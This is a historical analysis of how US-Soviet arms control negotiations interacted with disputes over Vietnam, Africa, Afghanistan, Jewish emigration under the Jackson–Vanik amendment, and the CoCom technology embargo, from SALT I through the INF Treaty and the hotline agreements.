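Kissinger argues that linkage was by then working in America's favour. Moscow needed a summit to balance Nixon's visit to Beijing earlier that year, and the German treaties still awaited ratification. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, said the leaders never seriously considered cancelling the summit. He also said the Soviet military saw arms limits as a way to gain time to close the technological gap with the United States.

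So Soviet leaders had strong reasons to tolerate an attack on their ally, but the bargain Nixon had described in 1969 required them to earn cooperation on arms by showing restraint elsewhere. In practice, both governments kept arms control apart from the war. Nixon signed the SALT I agreements while North Vietnam was using Soviet weapons in a major offensive, and Brezhnev signed them while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam.

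Kissinger also argues that seeing Nixon in Moscow showed Hanoi how isolated it was, and that this almost certainly contributed to the later breakthrough in the Vietnam negotiations. That is plausible, but he is judging his own policy, and North Vietnam had other reasons to settle, including the failure of its offensive to win the war.

#### Grain and trade

In January 1972 Dobrynin said that the Kremlin was eager to sign both trade and SALT agreements at the summit. Kissinger avoided a commitment on trade and discouraged American officials from concluding talks on grain sales, tariffs or Siberian gas. According to the CIA-held study, he preferred to put economic agreements last in the sequence of linked agreements because he saw most of them as pure favours to the Soviets.

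The deals followed the summit. In July the Soviet Union agreed to buy at least $750 million of American grain over three years, partly on American credit. In October the two governments signed a trade agreement in which the United States promised to lower its tariffs on Soviet goods to the normal level.

Moscow could therefore hope for trade as a reward if relations went well. It is hard to say how much this contributed to SALT I, because China, Germany and the arms race had already given Soviet leaders reasons to sign. Rusk had concluded in 1964 that they would not make political concessions for trade. Nixon also could not deliver the whole reward himself, because Congress had to approve the lower tariffs, and it tied them to Jewish emigration in the Jackson–Vanik amendment. Problems with the grain sales gave opponents of détente, the easing of tension with Moscow, another reason to attack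 it.

May 1972 does not show that arms control can survive an economic conflict, because economic relations were improving at the time.

### Carter and the Ogaden

President Jimmy Carter's advisers disagreed about linkage during the negotiations for SALT II, a longer-term treaty with equal ceilings for both sides. In July 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia, and the Soviet Union sent weapons and helped bring in Cuban troops to defend Ethiopia. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, argued that Moscow would intervene elsewhere in Africa if it faced no consequences. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought an arms agreement mattered far more than American frustration over Africa. The Office of the Historian describes a debate over whether to make progress on SALT depend on Soviet withdrawal from the region.

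Even Brzezinski sometimes wanted to keep talking. In January 1978 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, wanted to postpone separate talks on limiting forces in the Indian Ocean. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski (1978) sided with the majority, who preferred to hold the talks and use them to deliver a stiff message about the war. The talks went ahead in February, and that round was the last.

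Brzezinski also gave the warning in person, angrily telling Soviet ambassador Dobrynin on 1 March that the war could damage relations that year, according to *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1978). Dobrynin refused to assure him that the Soviets would withdraw, according to a summary of a conversation between them that month published by the UMD Digital Archive (1978).

Washington got one thing it wanted when the Ethiopian army stopped at the Somali border. Vance told Dobrynin on 16 March that he was pleased, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980*. But this is weak evidence for linkage, because Ethiopia had its own reasons not to invade Somalia and an American envoy had also gone to see its leader.

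Vance and Carter raised the Horn of Africa with Soviet officials several times, which increased tension, but they kept negotiating SALT II. Carter's approach therefore caused some of the diplomatic friction of linkage without imposing its main penalty, holding up the arms talks. In his memoirs Brzezinski wrote that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". He meant that a weak response there had encouraged Soviet adventures that later destroyed support for the treaty. Vance's supporters could answer that talk of linkage had itself led Americans to judge the treaty by events in Africa.

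### Afghanistan and the unratified treaty

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna in June 1979. The treaty already had strong opponents in the Senate. A week before the summit, Carter had announced that he would build a new missile, the MX, which Brzezinski considered necessary partly to neutralize that opposition. In late December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

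Carter also stopped the sale of about 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union and tightened controls on technology exports. He still allowed the 8 million tonnes that the United States had promised under a 1975 agreement. The Soviet Union replaced much of the lost grain by buying from Argentina and other countries, while American farmers complained about losing a customer. President Ronald Reagan ended the embargo in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

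Both governments nevertheless said they would respect SALT II's main limits, and they largely did, although each accused the other of violations. Reagan kept to this policy for years despite having campaigned against the treaty. The United States did not deliberately exceed a limit until November 1986, almost a year after the treaty would have expired. Kissinger notes that every administration also observed the 1972 Interim Agreement after it lapsed, including those of presidents who had criticized it.

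Here arms limits survived a worsening economic conflict, at least in practice. They were probably close to self-enforcing, since either side could expect the other to match a build-up. They were also hard to disrupt with an embargo, because each side checked the other's compliance mainly with its own satellites and other equipment and did not need to send inspectors or parts across the border.

But the unratified treaty achieved less than a ratified one would have. SALT II required both sides to come down to 2,250 missile launchers and bombers by the end of 1981. The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 250, and it did not. A government could keep its forces at roughly their existing level just by holding back, but to reduce them it had to give up weapons for a treaty the other side had not ratified.

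### Kissinger's defence and its critics

Kissinger's main argument for linkage is that without it, arms control could become a "safety valve" for Soviet expansion. In Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, an excerpt from his memoirs, he explains that whenever the Soviets acted aggressively, people would argue that the new tension had made arms talks even more important. Moscow could then invade a country and be offered negotiations in response. Johnson's pursuit of a summit in the months after the invasion of Czechoslovakia fits this description well.

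He also argued that the balance of arms rarely brought countries close to war. At a press briefing in February 1969, recorded by the Office of the Historian, he said it would be hard to name an incident in the previous twenty years that arms had caused, but easy to name many that political conflict had caused. If he was right, a missile treaty that ignored political conflict would do little to prevent war. But even if arms control is not enough, it does not follow that withholding it would make the Soviet Union behave better.

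Critics of linkage doubted that it would change Soviet conduct, because Moscow kept refusing the bargain and Washington needed SALT too. Many American liberals shared the Soviet view that limiting strategic weapons ranked above other disputes, according to an April 1978 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1978).

During his first term, Nixon wanted an arms agreement too much for a threat to withhold it to be very credible. In 1970, when he wanted a summit partly to calm opposition to the Vietnam war, the Soviets began to set conditions of their own, and Kissinger later wrote that "they were playing our game of 1969". The Soviet missile force was growing quickly while the number of American missiles hardly changed, and Congress was reluctant to pay for missile defences. Garrity and Mahan quote Nixon telling his chief of staff in 1971 that SALT was "enormously important".

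Kissinger's case is stronger as a claim about American politics. Nixon had warned Dobrynin in 1969 that a crisis could deprive a treaty of its support in the Senate, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan later did to SALT II. Carter could have refused to link the treaty to the invasion, but he would still have needed 67 votes in the Senate.

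## What happened when Congress tied trade to emigration?

Congress could also create a link that the president did not want. It made normal trade with communist countries depend on whether they let their citizens leave, despite Nixon and Kissinger's objections. The Soviet Union rejected these terms in January 1975 and gave up the trade agreement it had signed in 1972. The arms talks went on, but the condition applied to Russia until 2012.

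### How the law works

The Jackson–Vanik amendment takes its name from Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik. It is section 402 of the Trade Act of 1974 and applies to "nonmarket economy" countries, which in practice meant communist ones. Under the U.S. Code's *Freedom of emigration in East-West trade*, such a country loses three benefits if the president determines that it denies its citizens the right to emigrate, or charges them more than a nominal fee for leaving or wanting to leave:

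- normal tariffs on its exports to the United States, then known as most-favoured-nation treatment
- American government credits and guarantees
- the chance to conclude a commercial agreement with the United States

The president can restore the benefits by reporting to Congress every six months that the country complies fully. He can also waive the requirement, usually for a year at a time, if he reports that this will promote freer emigration and that he has received assurances about the country's future practices. Neither step needs congressional approval, but Congress can overturn either by passing a resolution (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*). The text mentions "fundamental human rights", but its conditions concern only emigration. This was tactical linkage, because the number of people leaving the Soviet Union had no effect on what a tariff cut could achieve.

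Another law made the reward much smaller. An amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson III limited new credits to the Soviet Union from the Export-Import Bank, a US agency that finances American exports, to $300 million over four years. Only Congress could raise the limit. In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger* (1974), Ambassador Dobrynin reports telling Kissinger that $75 million a year was "next to nothing" for two such large countries. The encyclopedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* puts Soviet hopes for American credits at up to $40 billion, more than 100 times the limit.

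### From the exit tax to the Soviet rejection

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated emigrants for their degrees. The fee could reach the equivalent of tens of thousands of dollars, and in practice it fell mainly on Jews who wanted to go to Israel or the United States. Freedman (1982), in *Soviet Jewry and Soviet Foreign Policy*, suggests possible motives, including pleasing Arab governments, keeping scientists at home and earning Western money. Brezhnev reportedly called the fee a "bureaucratic bungle".

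Jackson and Vanik introduced their proposal in early October, shortly before the two governments signed the trade agreement. By the end of the year Moscow had stopped collecting the tax. Freedman regards this as the clearest sign until then that Western concern could change Soviet emigration policy. Moscow may have given up little, since, according to The Forward, a KGB study found that only 13 percent of the early emigrants had a college education. Even so, the prospect of a law had brought a result. Jackson and Vanik still reintroduced the proposal in 1973, so ending the tax did not free Moscow from the condition.

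Nixon and Kissinger preferred quiet diplomacy. In the memoirs that Time excerpted, Kissinger claims he and Nixon raised Jewish emigration from 400 in 1968 to 35,000 by 1973 and obtained a Soviet promise of 45,000. Jackson then demanded 100,000 emigrants of all nationalities. Kissinger spent much of 1974 negotiating with both Jackson and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko.

In letters exchanged on 18 October, Kissinger described Soviet assurances that officials would not obstruct or punish people who applied to leave, and Jackson named 60,000 emigrants a year as a benchmark. Three days later the White House said that Kissinger's letter contained all the assurances it had received, which meant that Moscow had not promised Jackson's number. The White House statement is reproduced with Sonnenfeldt's *Message From the Counselor of the Department of State* (1974).

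Gromyko objected even to Kissinger's version. In a letter of 26 October, he complained of a "distorted impression" and denied that his government had given any assurances on easing emigration, according to *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*, an article by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), a news service. Kissinger kept the letter private. On 3 December he told the Senate Finance Committee that there was no formal agreement and that Moscow would immediately repudiate any claim of one. JTA reported that he conceded the understanding rested on "faith" and warned that a ceiling on credits might lead Moscow to refuse the whole package.

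The Soviet news agency TASS published Gromyko's letter on 18 December, while Kissinger was having breakfast with Dobrynin. Kissinger was furious until Dobrynin brought up the limit on credits. Kissinger then said his assistants had failed to tell him about it. Dobrynin doubted this, with good reason, since Kissinger had warned senators about such a limit two weeks earlier.

Congress passed both measures anyway. President Gerald Ford signed the Trade Act on 3 January 1975, and on 14 January Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not accept trade on these terms.

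Moscow objected to both the interference and the small reward, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. Jackson argued that Soviet leaders mainly wanted American capital at subsidized interest rates, according to JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*. But when he suggested raising the credit limit to $1 billion, Dobrynin confirmed to Kissinger that this would not be enough if the rest of the law stayed the same.

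### Did the law reduce emigration?

For 1970 onward, the table's totals add together the emigrants to Israel and elsewhere that Tolts (2021) counts in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union*. The 1968 and 1969 figures may be slightly low because they cover only arrivals in Israel, from JTA's *Soviet Aliya Figures*.

| Year | Jewish emigrants (thousands) | US–Soviet relations |
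|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 0.2 | Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia |
| 1969 | 3 | SALT begins |
| 1970 | 1 | Soviet forces defend Egypt |
| 1971 | 13 | Kissinger visits Beijing |
| 1972 | 32 | SALT I, exit tax and trade agreement |
| 1973 | 35 | Congress debates the amendment |
| 1974 | 21 | Kissinger–Jackson letters |
| 1975 | 13 | Moscow rejects the trade terms |
| 1976 | 14 | Dispute over Angola |
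| 1977 | 17 | Ogaden war begins |
| 1978 | 29 | Tension over the Ogaden |
| 1979 | 51 | SALT II signed; Afghanistan invaded in December |
| 1980 | 21 | Grain embargo |

Kissinger told an audience in San Francisco that the law had "sharply reduced Soviet emigration" and deprived the United States of its economic leverage, JTA reported. But William Korey, who wrote a history of the amendment, points out in JTA's *Emigration of Soviet Jews Is Part of the Atmosphere of Detente* that the largest fall before 1980 came in 1974, before the law passed.

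Kissinger could have answered that a bill can provoke a government even before it becomes law. The October 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours is another possible explanation for the fall in emigration. In 1974 the number of emigrants going to Israel halved, from 33,300 to 16,700, while the number going elsewhere rose from 1,500 to 3,900.

The low figure for 1975 is hard to blame on the law alone, because Kissinger had reportedly advised Moscow not to increase emigration. On 15 January, the day after he announced the Soviet rejection, he and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller had lunch with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. According to Dobrynin (1975), in *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States*, the two men said that more emigration would only encourage opponents of détente, and recommended keeping it at its current level to show Congress that Moscow did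 not link emigration to trade. This is a Soviet account of a private conversation, but if it is accurate, Kissinger later blamed Congress for a result that he had encouraged.

Supporters of the law believe it worked later. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement* argues that emigration soared whenever Moscow wanted American trade, in 1978–1979 and again in 1989–1991. The 1979 peak shows that the law did not prevent high emigration. But the Soviet Union received no waiver until 1990, as the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out, so Soviet leaders in 1979 were at most acting in hope of a reward. By 1989–1991 the Soviet state was in severe crisis, which gave people more reason to leave and changed much else besides emigration policy.

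Emigration may instead have followed the general state of US–Soviet relations, which JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* calls the apparent "barometer". That explanation fits the rise of 1971–1973 and the fall in 1980, but emigration more than tripled between 1976 and 1979 while relations worsened.

Salitan (1989), in *The Dynamics of Emigration and Nationality in the Soviet Union*, compares Jews with ethnic Germans, the other large group that could leave. German emigration fell from 9,704 in 1976 to 7,226 in 1979, although Soviet relations with West Germany were improving. She thinks domestic policy mattered more: Jewish emigration freed jobs for other nationalities in the 1970s, and labour shortages gave Moscow a reason to keep people in the 1980s. Her comparison weakens the barometer theory, but her own theory is very flexible, since it uses domestic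 problems to explain both more emigration in the 1970s and less in the 1980s.

Freedman's version of the foreign-policy argument fits the comparison better. He thinks Soviet leaders allowed emigration when they wanted something from Washington, such as grain, technology or an arms agreement, or when they feared an American alliance with China. They could have had such reasons even when relations were poor. In 1979 they wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, and after the invasion of Afghanistan they had much less to hope for. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. The explanation also suggests that the law mattered less than either side in the argument supposed. The law probably did not start the decline in emigration, though it may have prolonged it, and it was at most one of several reasons for the later recovery.

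### Arms control in the same months

Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974, four weeks after Gromyko's letter. They agreed on the outline of SALT II, under which each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry several warheads aimed at separate targets. At a news conference, Kissinger guessed that the Soviet Union would have to reduce its forces by about 5 percent (*The Department of State Bulletin*, 1974).

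The same people were handling both the Jackson amendment and SALT. Kissinger discussed both in Moscow in late October, and on the day of Gromyko's letter he joked to Brezhnev that "Gromyko is the chief obstacle to SALT", according to the Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1974).

After the trade agreement failed, the two governments chose to compartmentalize and continue with arms control. At the lunch on 15 January, Kissinger and Rockefeller said that Ford agreed with a message from Brezhnev, who wanted progress in all other areas despite the setback in trade. Kissinger expected an arms agreement to be the main result of Brezhnev's next visit to the United States.

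Kissinger did not want to announce that choice. He told Dobrynin that some public ambiguity would help, because Congress might be more willing to change the trade law if it feared for détente. He kept trade and arms control apart in his dealings with Moscow but let Congress worry that they were linked.

The test was fairly mild. Washington imposed no new tariffs on Soviet goods, which remained subject to the higher rates in place since the early 1950s. Moscow lost access to larger credits and the prospect of lower tariffs, but grain sales and ordinary commerce could continue. The case therefore offers little evidence about whether arms talks would have survived a broad embargo.

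SALT II was not signed until June 1979, and Brezhnev never made the planned visit. The delay does not show that the trade dispute harmed the arms talks, because the war in Angola, the 1976 election and disagreements about the weapons themselves also slowed them. Kissinger and Brezhnev could negotiate on trade and arms separately, but both subjects faced the same opponent in Congress. Senator Jackson, who had led the fight over trade, also attacked the Vladivostok ceilings as too high and too expensive. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its records of the period describes a struggle over détente in Washington that lasted throughout Ford's presidency.

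### Why a link in law is hard to trade away

A president who links two issues privately can accept a vague promise and let the other government deny making it. Jackson–Vanik made this harder because the president had to tell Congress he had received assurances before he could grant a waiver. Soviet leaders had discussed emigration with Kissinger in private but publicly insisted it was nobody else's business.

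Kissinger found the law harder to change than he had expected. In January 1975 he told Dobrynin that the White House hoped to have it amended by the following spring. Dobrynin warned that the administration would have to finish sooner because 1976 was an election year. Congress did not amend the law.

The waiver gave presidents some freedom. By 2005 they had used it for 25 countries, and Pregelj notes that Congress had never managed to block a renewal. But a benefit that must be renewed every year is worth less to an exporter than a permanent one, and only Congress could make the benefit permanent.

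China's case shows the difference between a link made by a president and one made by law. China had received yearly waivers since 1980. In May 1993 President Bill Clinton issued an executive order that made the next year's renewal depend on human rights as well as emigration. A year later he acknowledged that China had not made enough progress, but he renewed its trade status anyway and stopped tying future renewals to the wider human rights conditions. He could drop those conditions alone because he had imposed them himself. He could not remove the emigration test because Congress had written it into law, so China still needed a yearly waiver until Congress passed a law in 2000 providing for permanent normal trade relations. Because China had kept its trade status without meeting Clinton's conditions, a similar threat would be less credible in future.

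Russia waited even longer to be released from the law. It had fully complied with the emigration rules every year since 1994, according to the EastWest Institute's *The Next Round on Jackson-Vanik*, but some human rights advocates still wanted to keep the law as leverage. Other objections concerned intellectual property and access to the Russian market, which had nothing to do with emigration.

When Russia joined the World Trade Organization in 2012, Congress finally had a strong commercial reason to end Jackson–Vanik for Russia, because American companies would not benefit from Russia's new, lower tariffs while the law applied. Congress ended it that December, and in the same act imposed visa bans and asset freezes on Russians it held responsible for the death of Sergei Magnitsky, a tax adviser who died in a Moscow jail in 2009, and for other serious abuses. Two weeks later Russia banned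 Americans from adopting Russian children.

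## How did arms control proceed under the CoCom embargo?

While Jackson–Vanik withheld a trade benefit from the Soviet Union, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States ran with its allies, tried to stop the country from getting strategic technology at all. CoCom's embargo lasted from January 1950 until after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the two superpowers signed all the nuclear arms agreements of the Cold War during that time. The embargo did little harm to these agreements, probably because they rarely required embargoed goods and Soviet leaders had long been used to the embargo. In the 1980s the embargo became stricter and arms control became more difficult, but the worst breakdown came from a dispute over missiles.

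### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no treaty. Its members probably relied on an unwritten gentlemen's agreement, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress. OTA counted seven founding members and eight more by 1953. In the 1980s the members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. None of them had a legal duty to follow CoCom's decisions. Each government applied the embargo through its own export laws, and CoCom could not punish a government that failed to do so.

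The members kept three lists:

- a munitions list of all military items
- an atomic energy list of nuclear reactors, their components and sources of fissionable material
- an industrial list of dual-use goods such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment

Members seldom argued about the first two lists. Most disputes were over the industrial list, which had three grades. Members agreed not to sell goods in the strictest grade, to sell those in the middle grade only in limited quantities, and to monitor how buyers used the rest.

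A member government could ask for an exception to the embargo. If a West German company wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet factory, its government took the request to Paris, where delegates met every week. Decisions had to be unanimous, so a single objection could block the sale. The rules called for an answer within 18 days, but American officials often took much longer. If the computer contained American technology, the company might also need a re-export licence from Washington. A government that lost could still declare that its national interest required the sale. Governments did this only about 12 times in 30 years.

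In practice, members approved most requests. In 1977, they rejected only 31 of 1,087, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. American companies led the world in computers, so the United States also made almost half of the requests that succeeded.

The United States had used linkage on its own allies to build the embargo. In 1949, its aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe. Under the Battle Act, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that exported restricted goods to the communist bloc. No president ever carried out the threat, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The allies stayed in CoCom anyway, but according to Mastanduno's *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990), American officials generally wanted broader and deeper restrictions than the allies did.

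### Arms control while the embargo was stable

The embargo was at its widest during the Korean War, when the list had 285 items by OTA's estimates. The list was down to 170 items by August 1954, and it changed little between 1965 (161 items) and 1976 (149 items). These counts are only a rough guide to the embargo's breadth, since one item might be a type of bearing and another might cover most computers. The value of approved exceptions is a better guide to how strictly members applied the list, although it covers sales to all the communist countries and is not adjusted for inflation.

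| Year | Embargo and related trade measures | Arms control |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | CoCom controls in their fourteenth year | Hotline agreement; Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| 1968 | Exceptions worth $8 million | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| 1972 | Exceptions worth $124 million | SALT I |
| 1975 | Exceptions worth $185 million | Soviet Union joins talks among nuclear suppliers |
| 1979 | Washington lifts its block on a computer sale | SALT II signed |
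| 1980 | CoCom stops granting exceptions for the Soviet Union; US grain embargo | SALT II shelved; preliminary talks on intermediate-range missiles |
| 1982 | Pipeline sanctions, June to November | Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) open in June |
| 1983 | New US–Soviet grain agreement | Soviet walkout in November |
| 1984 | No exceptions | Hotline upgrade |
| 1987 | Toshiba–Kongsberg affair | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |
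| 1989 | Washington drops its no-exceptions policy | INF inspections continue |

The first two agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought the superpowers close to nuclear war. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Each side could detect the other's larger above-ground tests with its own instruments, so the treaty required no trade or travel between them.

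The Non-Proliferation Treaty came five years later, when CoCom was granting very few exceptions and the United States was fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam. The historian Stephan Kieninger takes the treaty as proof that President Johnson could pursue arms control despite the war. The superpowers also had a strong common interest in it, since neither wanted West Germany or other countries to acquire nuclear weapons.

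The embargo loosened in practice during the SALT years, as the value of exceptions rose from $19 million in 1969 to $214 million in 1977. We therefore can't infer from SALT how arms control would have fared under a tightening embargo. President Carter did tighten it briefly in July 1978, when he refused an American company, Sperry-Univac, a licence to sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS while Moscow was putting dissidents on trial. He reversed the decision in April 1979, and the contract then went to a French company. The SALT II negotiators kept working throughout and finished the treaty that June, but a dispute over one computer is a weak test of whether arms control could withstand a tighter embargo.

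A much larger change followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. The National Academies report that Washington persuaded its partners to adopt a policy of no exceptions to the CoCom embargo. Carter had already asked the Senate to put off SALT II because of the invasion, so the stricter embargo did not cause that delay. Arms control did not stop completely. In October 1980, while the grain embargo was still in force, American and Soviet officials held preliminary talks in Geneva on intermediate-range missiles, which, if launched from the Soviet Union, could reach Western Europe but not the United States.

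### Poland and the pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law to crush the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan held Moscow responsible and stopped licensing exports of American high technology and oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. He especially wanted to obstruct a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe and earn the Soviet Union large amounts of Western currency. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American designs, even where they had already signed contracts.

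Three crises tested arms control in the 1980s, and this was the only one in which Washington imposed major new economic sanctions on the Soviet Union. It is therefore the best test of whether the talks could survive a worsening economic conflict. The talks did survive, and START opened in Geneva on 29 June, 11 days after Reagan widened the sanctions.

But Washington had first delayed the talks. In January 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig declined to set a date for START because of martial law in Poland. This was linkage, though the delay may also have suited the administration. In an oral history for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Edward Rowny, the chief American negotiator, later gave two other reasons for the slow start. Reagan did not want to negotiate before he knew what forces the United States would have, and officials were busy preparing for talks on intermediate-range missiles.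 If Rowny was right, the talks would have started late even without martial law.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles, which had opened two weeks before martial law, resumed in January. Washington was therefore delaying one set of nuclear talks with Moscow over Poland while continuing another. It kept the missile talks going because NATO had decided in 1979 to put new American missiles in Western Europe unless negotiations made them unnecessary. European governments facing large protests needed the negotiations to continue, and a break over Poland would have made it harder for them to accept the missiles.

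In July 1982, at the height of the pipeline dispute, negotiators Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky worked out an informal compromise known as the "walk in the woods". It would have allowed each side 75 missile launchers in Europe and no American Pershing II missiles, which the Soviets particularly feared. Kieninger writes that Moscow rejected the package in September. Officials in Washington had also objected to giving up the Pershing II, so the compromise had opponents on both sides for reasons unrelated to the pipeline.

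The sanctions also hurt America's allies. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy had jobs and energy supplies at stake, and their governments backed the companies that wanted to honour their contracts. Even Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister and a close friend of Reagan, opposed the sanctions. Soviet leaders had little reason to leave the arms talks over sanctions that were dividing NATO, particularly as they hoped to persuade Europeans to refuse the American missiles. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, less than five months after widening them.

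### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. George Shultz, who had replaced Haig as secretary of state, was due to meet Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko a week later, and many officials wanted Reagan to cancel. Shultz recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) that Reagan told him to go ahead and sent the arms negotiators back to Geneva. During the meeting, Gromyko got up to leave but came back. The interpreter told Shultz it was the most difficult meeting he had ever observed.

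Reagan kept only some issues separate. He punished Moscow in areas where the United States lost little, suspending talks on new consulates and cultural exchanges, which Shultz had proposed that spring to improve relations. But he continued the arms talks and left in place the five-year grain agreement that the two governments had signed in August, which preserved a trade that American farmers wanted.

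This was compartmentalization, and Reagan's rejection of advice to do the opposite is clear evidence that he chose it. The episode is weaker evidence about trade conflict, because the shock came from 269 deaths and Washington imposed few economic penalties in response.

The talks continued for less than three more months. In November the first of NATO's new missiles arrived in Europe, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the negotiations on intermediate-range forces. In December the Soviets declined to set a date for resuming START. Reagan's decision to separate the talks from the airliner had protected them from that crisis, but not from a dispute over the weapons they were meant to limit. Shultz and Gromyko met in Geneva in January 1985 for what the Los Angeles Times (1985) called the first superpower arms control talks in 13 months.

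### Shultz's case against reflexive linkage

Shultz spoke in Los Angeles on 18 October 1984 to a research centre run by the Rand Corporation and the University of California. (The notes to the State Department's *Talking Points for Secretary of State Shultz* give the date and place.) He accepted that Soviet conduct in one area would affect the rest of the relationship. But he argued that if Washington automatically broke off talks whenever Moscow misbehaved, Moscow would set the pace of relations.

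In his 2011 article, Shultz added two objections about incentives. Linkage could encourage the Soviets to do something bad so that they could later give it up in exchange for something they wanted. And if they did something good, linkage put pressure on the United States to go along with something else they were doing wrong. Kissinger feared that Moscow would face no penalty for aggression if talks continued, whereas Shultz feared that it would be rewarded for stopping. Both could happen, but Shultz gave no example of the Soviets creating a problem in order to bargain it away.

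Shultz also treated Carter's policy as a warning, saying that Carter had "shut down everything" after the invasion of Afghanistan, including arms negotiations. He exaggerated, since the Geneva arms talks took place in October 1980. But he was right that contact between senior officials had become rare, and West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had warned him that this was dangerous.

Reagan and Shultz still raised every major dispute with Moscow. According to the Office of the Historian, a January 1983 policy directive set out four subjects: arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and relations between the two countries. They discussed all four together without requiring progress on one before moving on another. Under the levels of separation described earlier, the subjects shared an agenda and often the same negotiators, but an act in one area did not have to bring retaliation in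 another.

Shultz did not promise to keep subjects separate in every case. In his notes from a White House meeting (*Handwritten Notes by Secretary of State Shultz*, 1986), he cited the decision to send negotiators back to Geneva after the airliner was destroyed as an example of Reagan's approach. He wrote that the United States would pursue its interests independently "where it is to our advantage". He based this on advantage rather than a principle of separation, so the same reasoning could have supported linkage where Washington expected it to work.

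### Toshiba and the INF Treaty

In the spring of 1987 Americans learned that two companies from CoCom countries had helped the Soviet navy. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, had sold a Soviet shipyard large computer-controlled milling machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had supplied the controllers. The machines could shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter and so harder to track. The exporters had obtained their licences by describing the equipment as simpler than it was. How much the machines helped is disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun getting quieter before they arrived.

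Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and the Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products. The final law, passed in 1988, imposed its harshest import bans on the two companies that had taken part in the sale. Congress was angry mainly at Japan and Norway, which were supposed to enforce the embargo. The Soviet Union had bought the machines, but it was already under embargo, so Congress had little more to restrict. The affair strained CoCom more than it strained relations with Moscow, so it is weak evidence about whether arms control can survive a trade conflict between the parties.

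Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991. They negotiated the treaty, ratified it and began carrying it out while the no-exceptions policy still applied to the Soviet Union.

Linkage within arms control was a greater threat to the treaty. Soviet negotiators had tied missile cuts to limits on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for defences in space against nuclear missiles. The link was substantive, since good defences would make the remaining missiles less effective, but Reagan refused to accept the limits. In February 1987 Gorbachev offered to settle intermediate-range missiles separately, and the treaty was ready within ten months. Strategic missiles stayed linked to defences. The Harvard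 Crimson's *Reagan, Shultz Debate Summit Results* (1987) reported that, days after the signing, Shultz said the Soviets had still not promised to sign a strategic arms treaty without limits on the defence plan. The two governments did not sign START until 1991.

### The hotline and the nuclear suppliers

In most of these agreements, the superpowers limited their own forces and monitored each other from a distance. But in two cases, they needed to cooperate on the kind of goods that CoCom controlled.

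During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow had taken hours to arrive. The hotline agreement of June 1963 provided a direct teleprinter link. Each side supplied the other with machines that printed its own alphabet. The engineers encrypted the messages with a commercial Norwegian device, which combined each one with a tape of random characters that was used only once. Nobody could read an intercepted message without a copy of its tape, so neither side had to show the other its own coding technology to keep the link secret. Each side made the tapes for the messages it sent and delivered them through its embassy.

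In July 1984, eight months after the Soviet walkout in Geneva, the two governments agreed to add a fax link that could send maps and charts. The link required more advanced equipment, including microprocessors that read the random characters from floppy disks. In August 1985 Congress passed a resolution authorizing the Secretary of Defense to supply the Soviet Union with the equipment and services it needed, as long as Moscow paid for them. This in effect made an exception to the American restrictions. CoCom kept its proceedings secret, so it is hard to know whether its members also had to approve an exception. The amount of equipment was small, both sides knew what it was for, and it would have had little other use.

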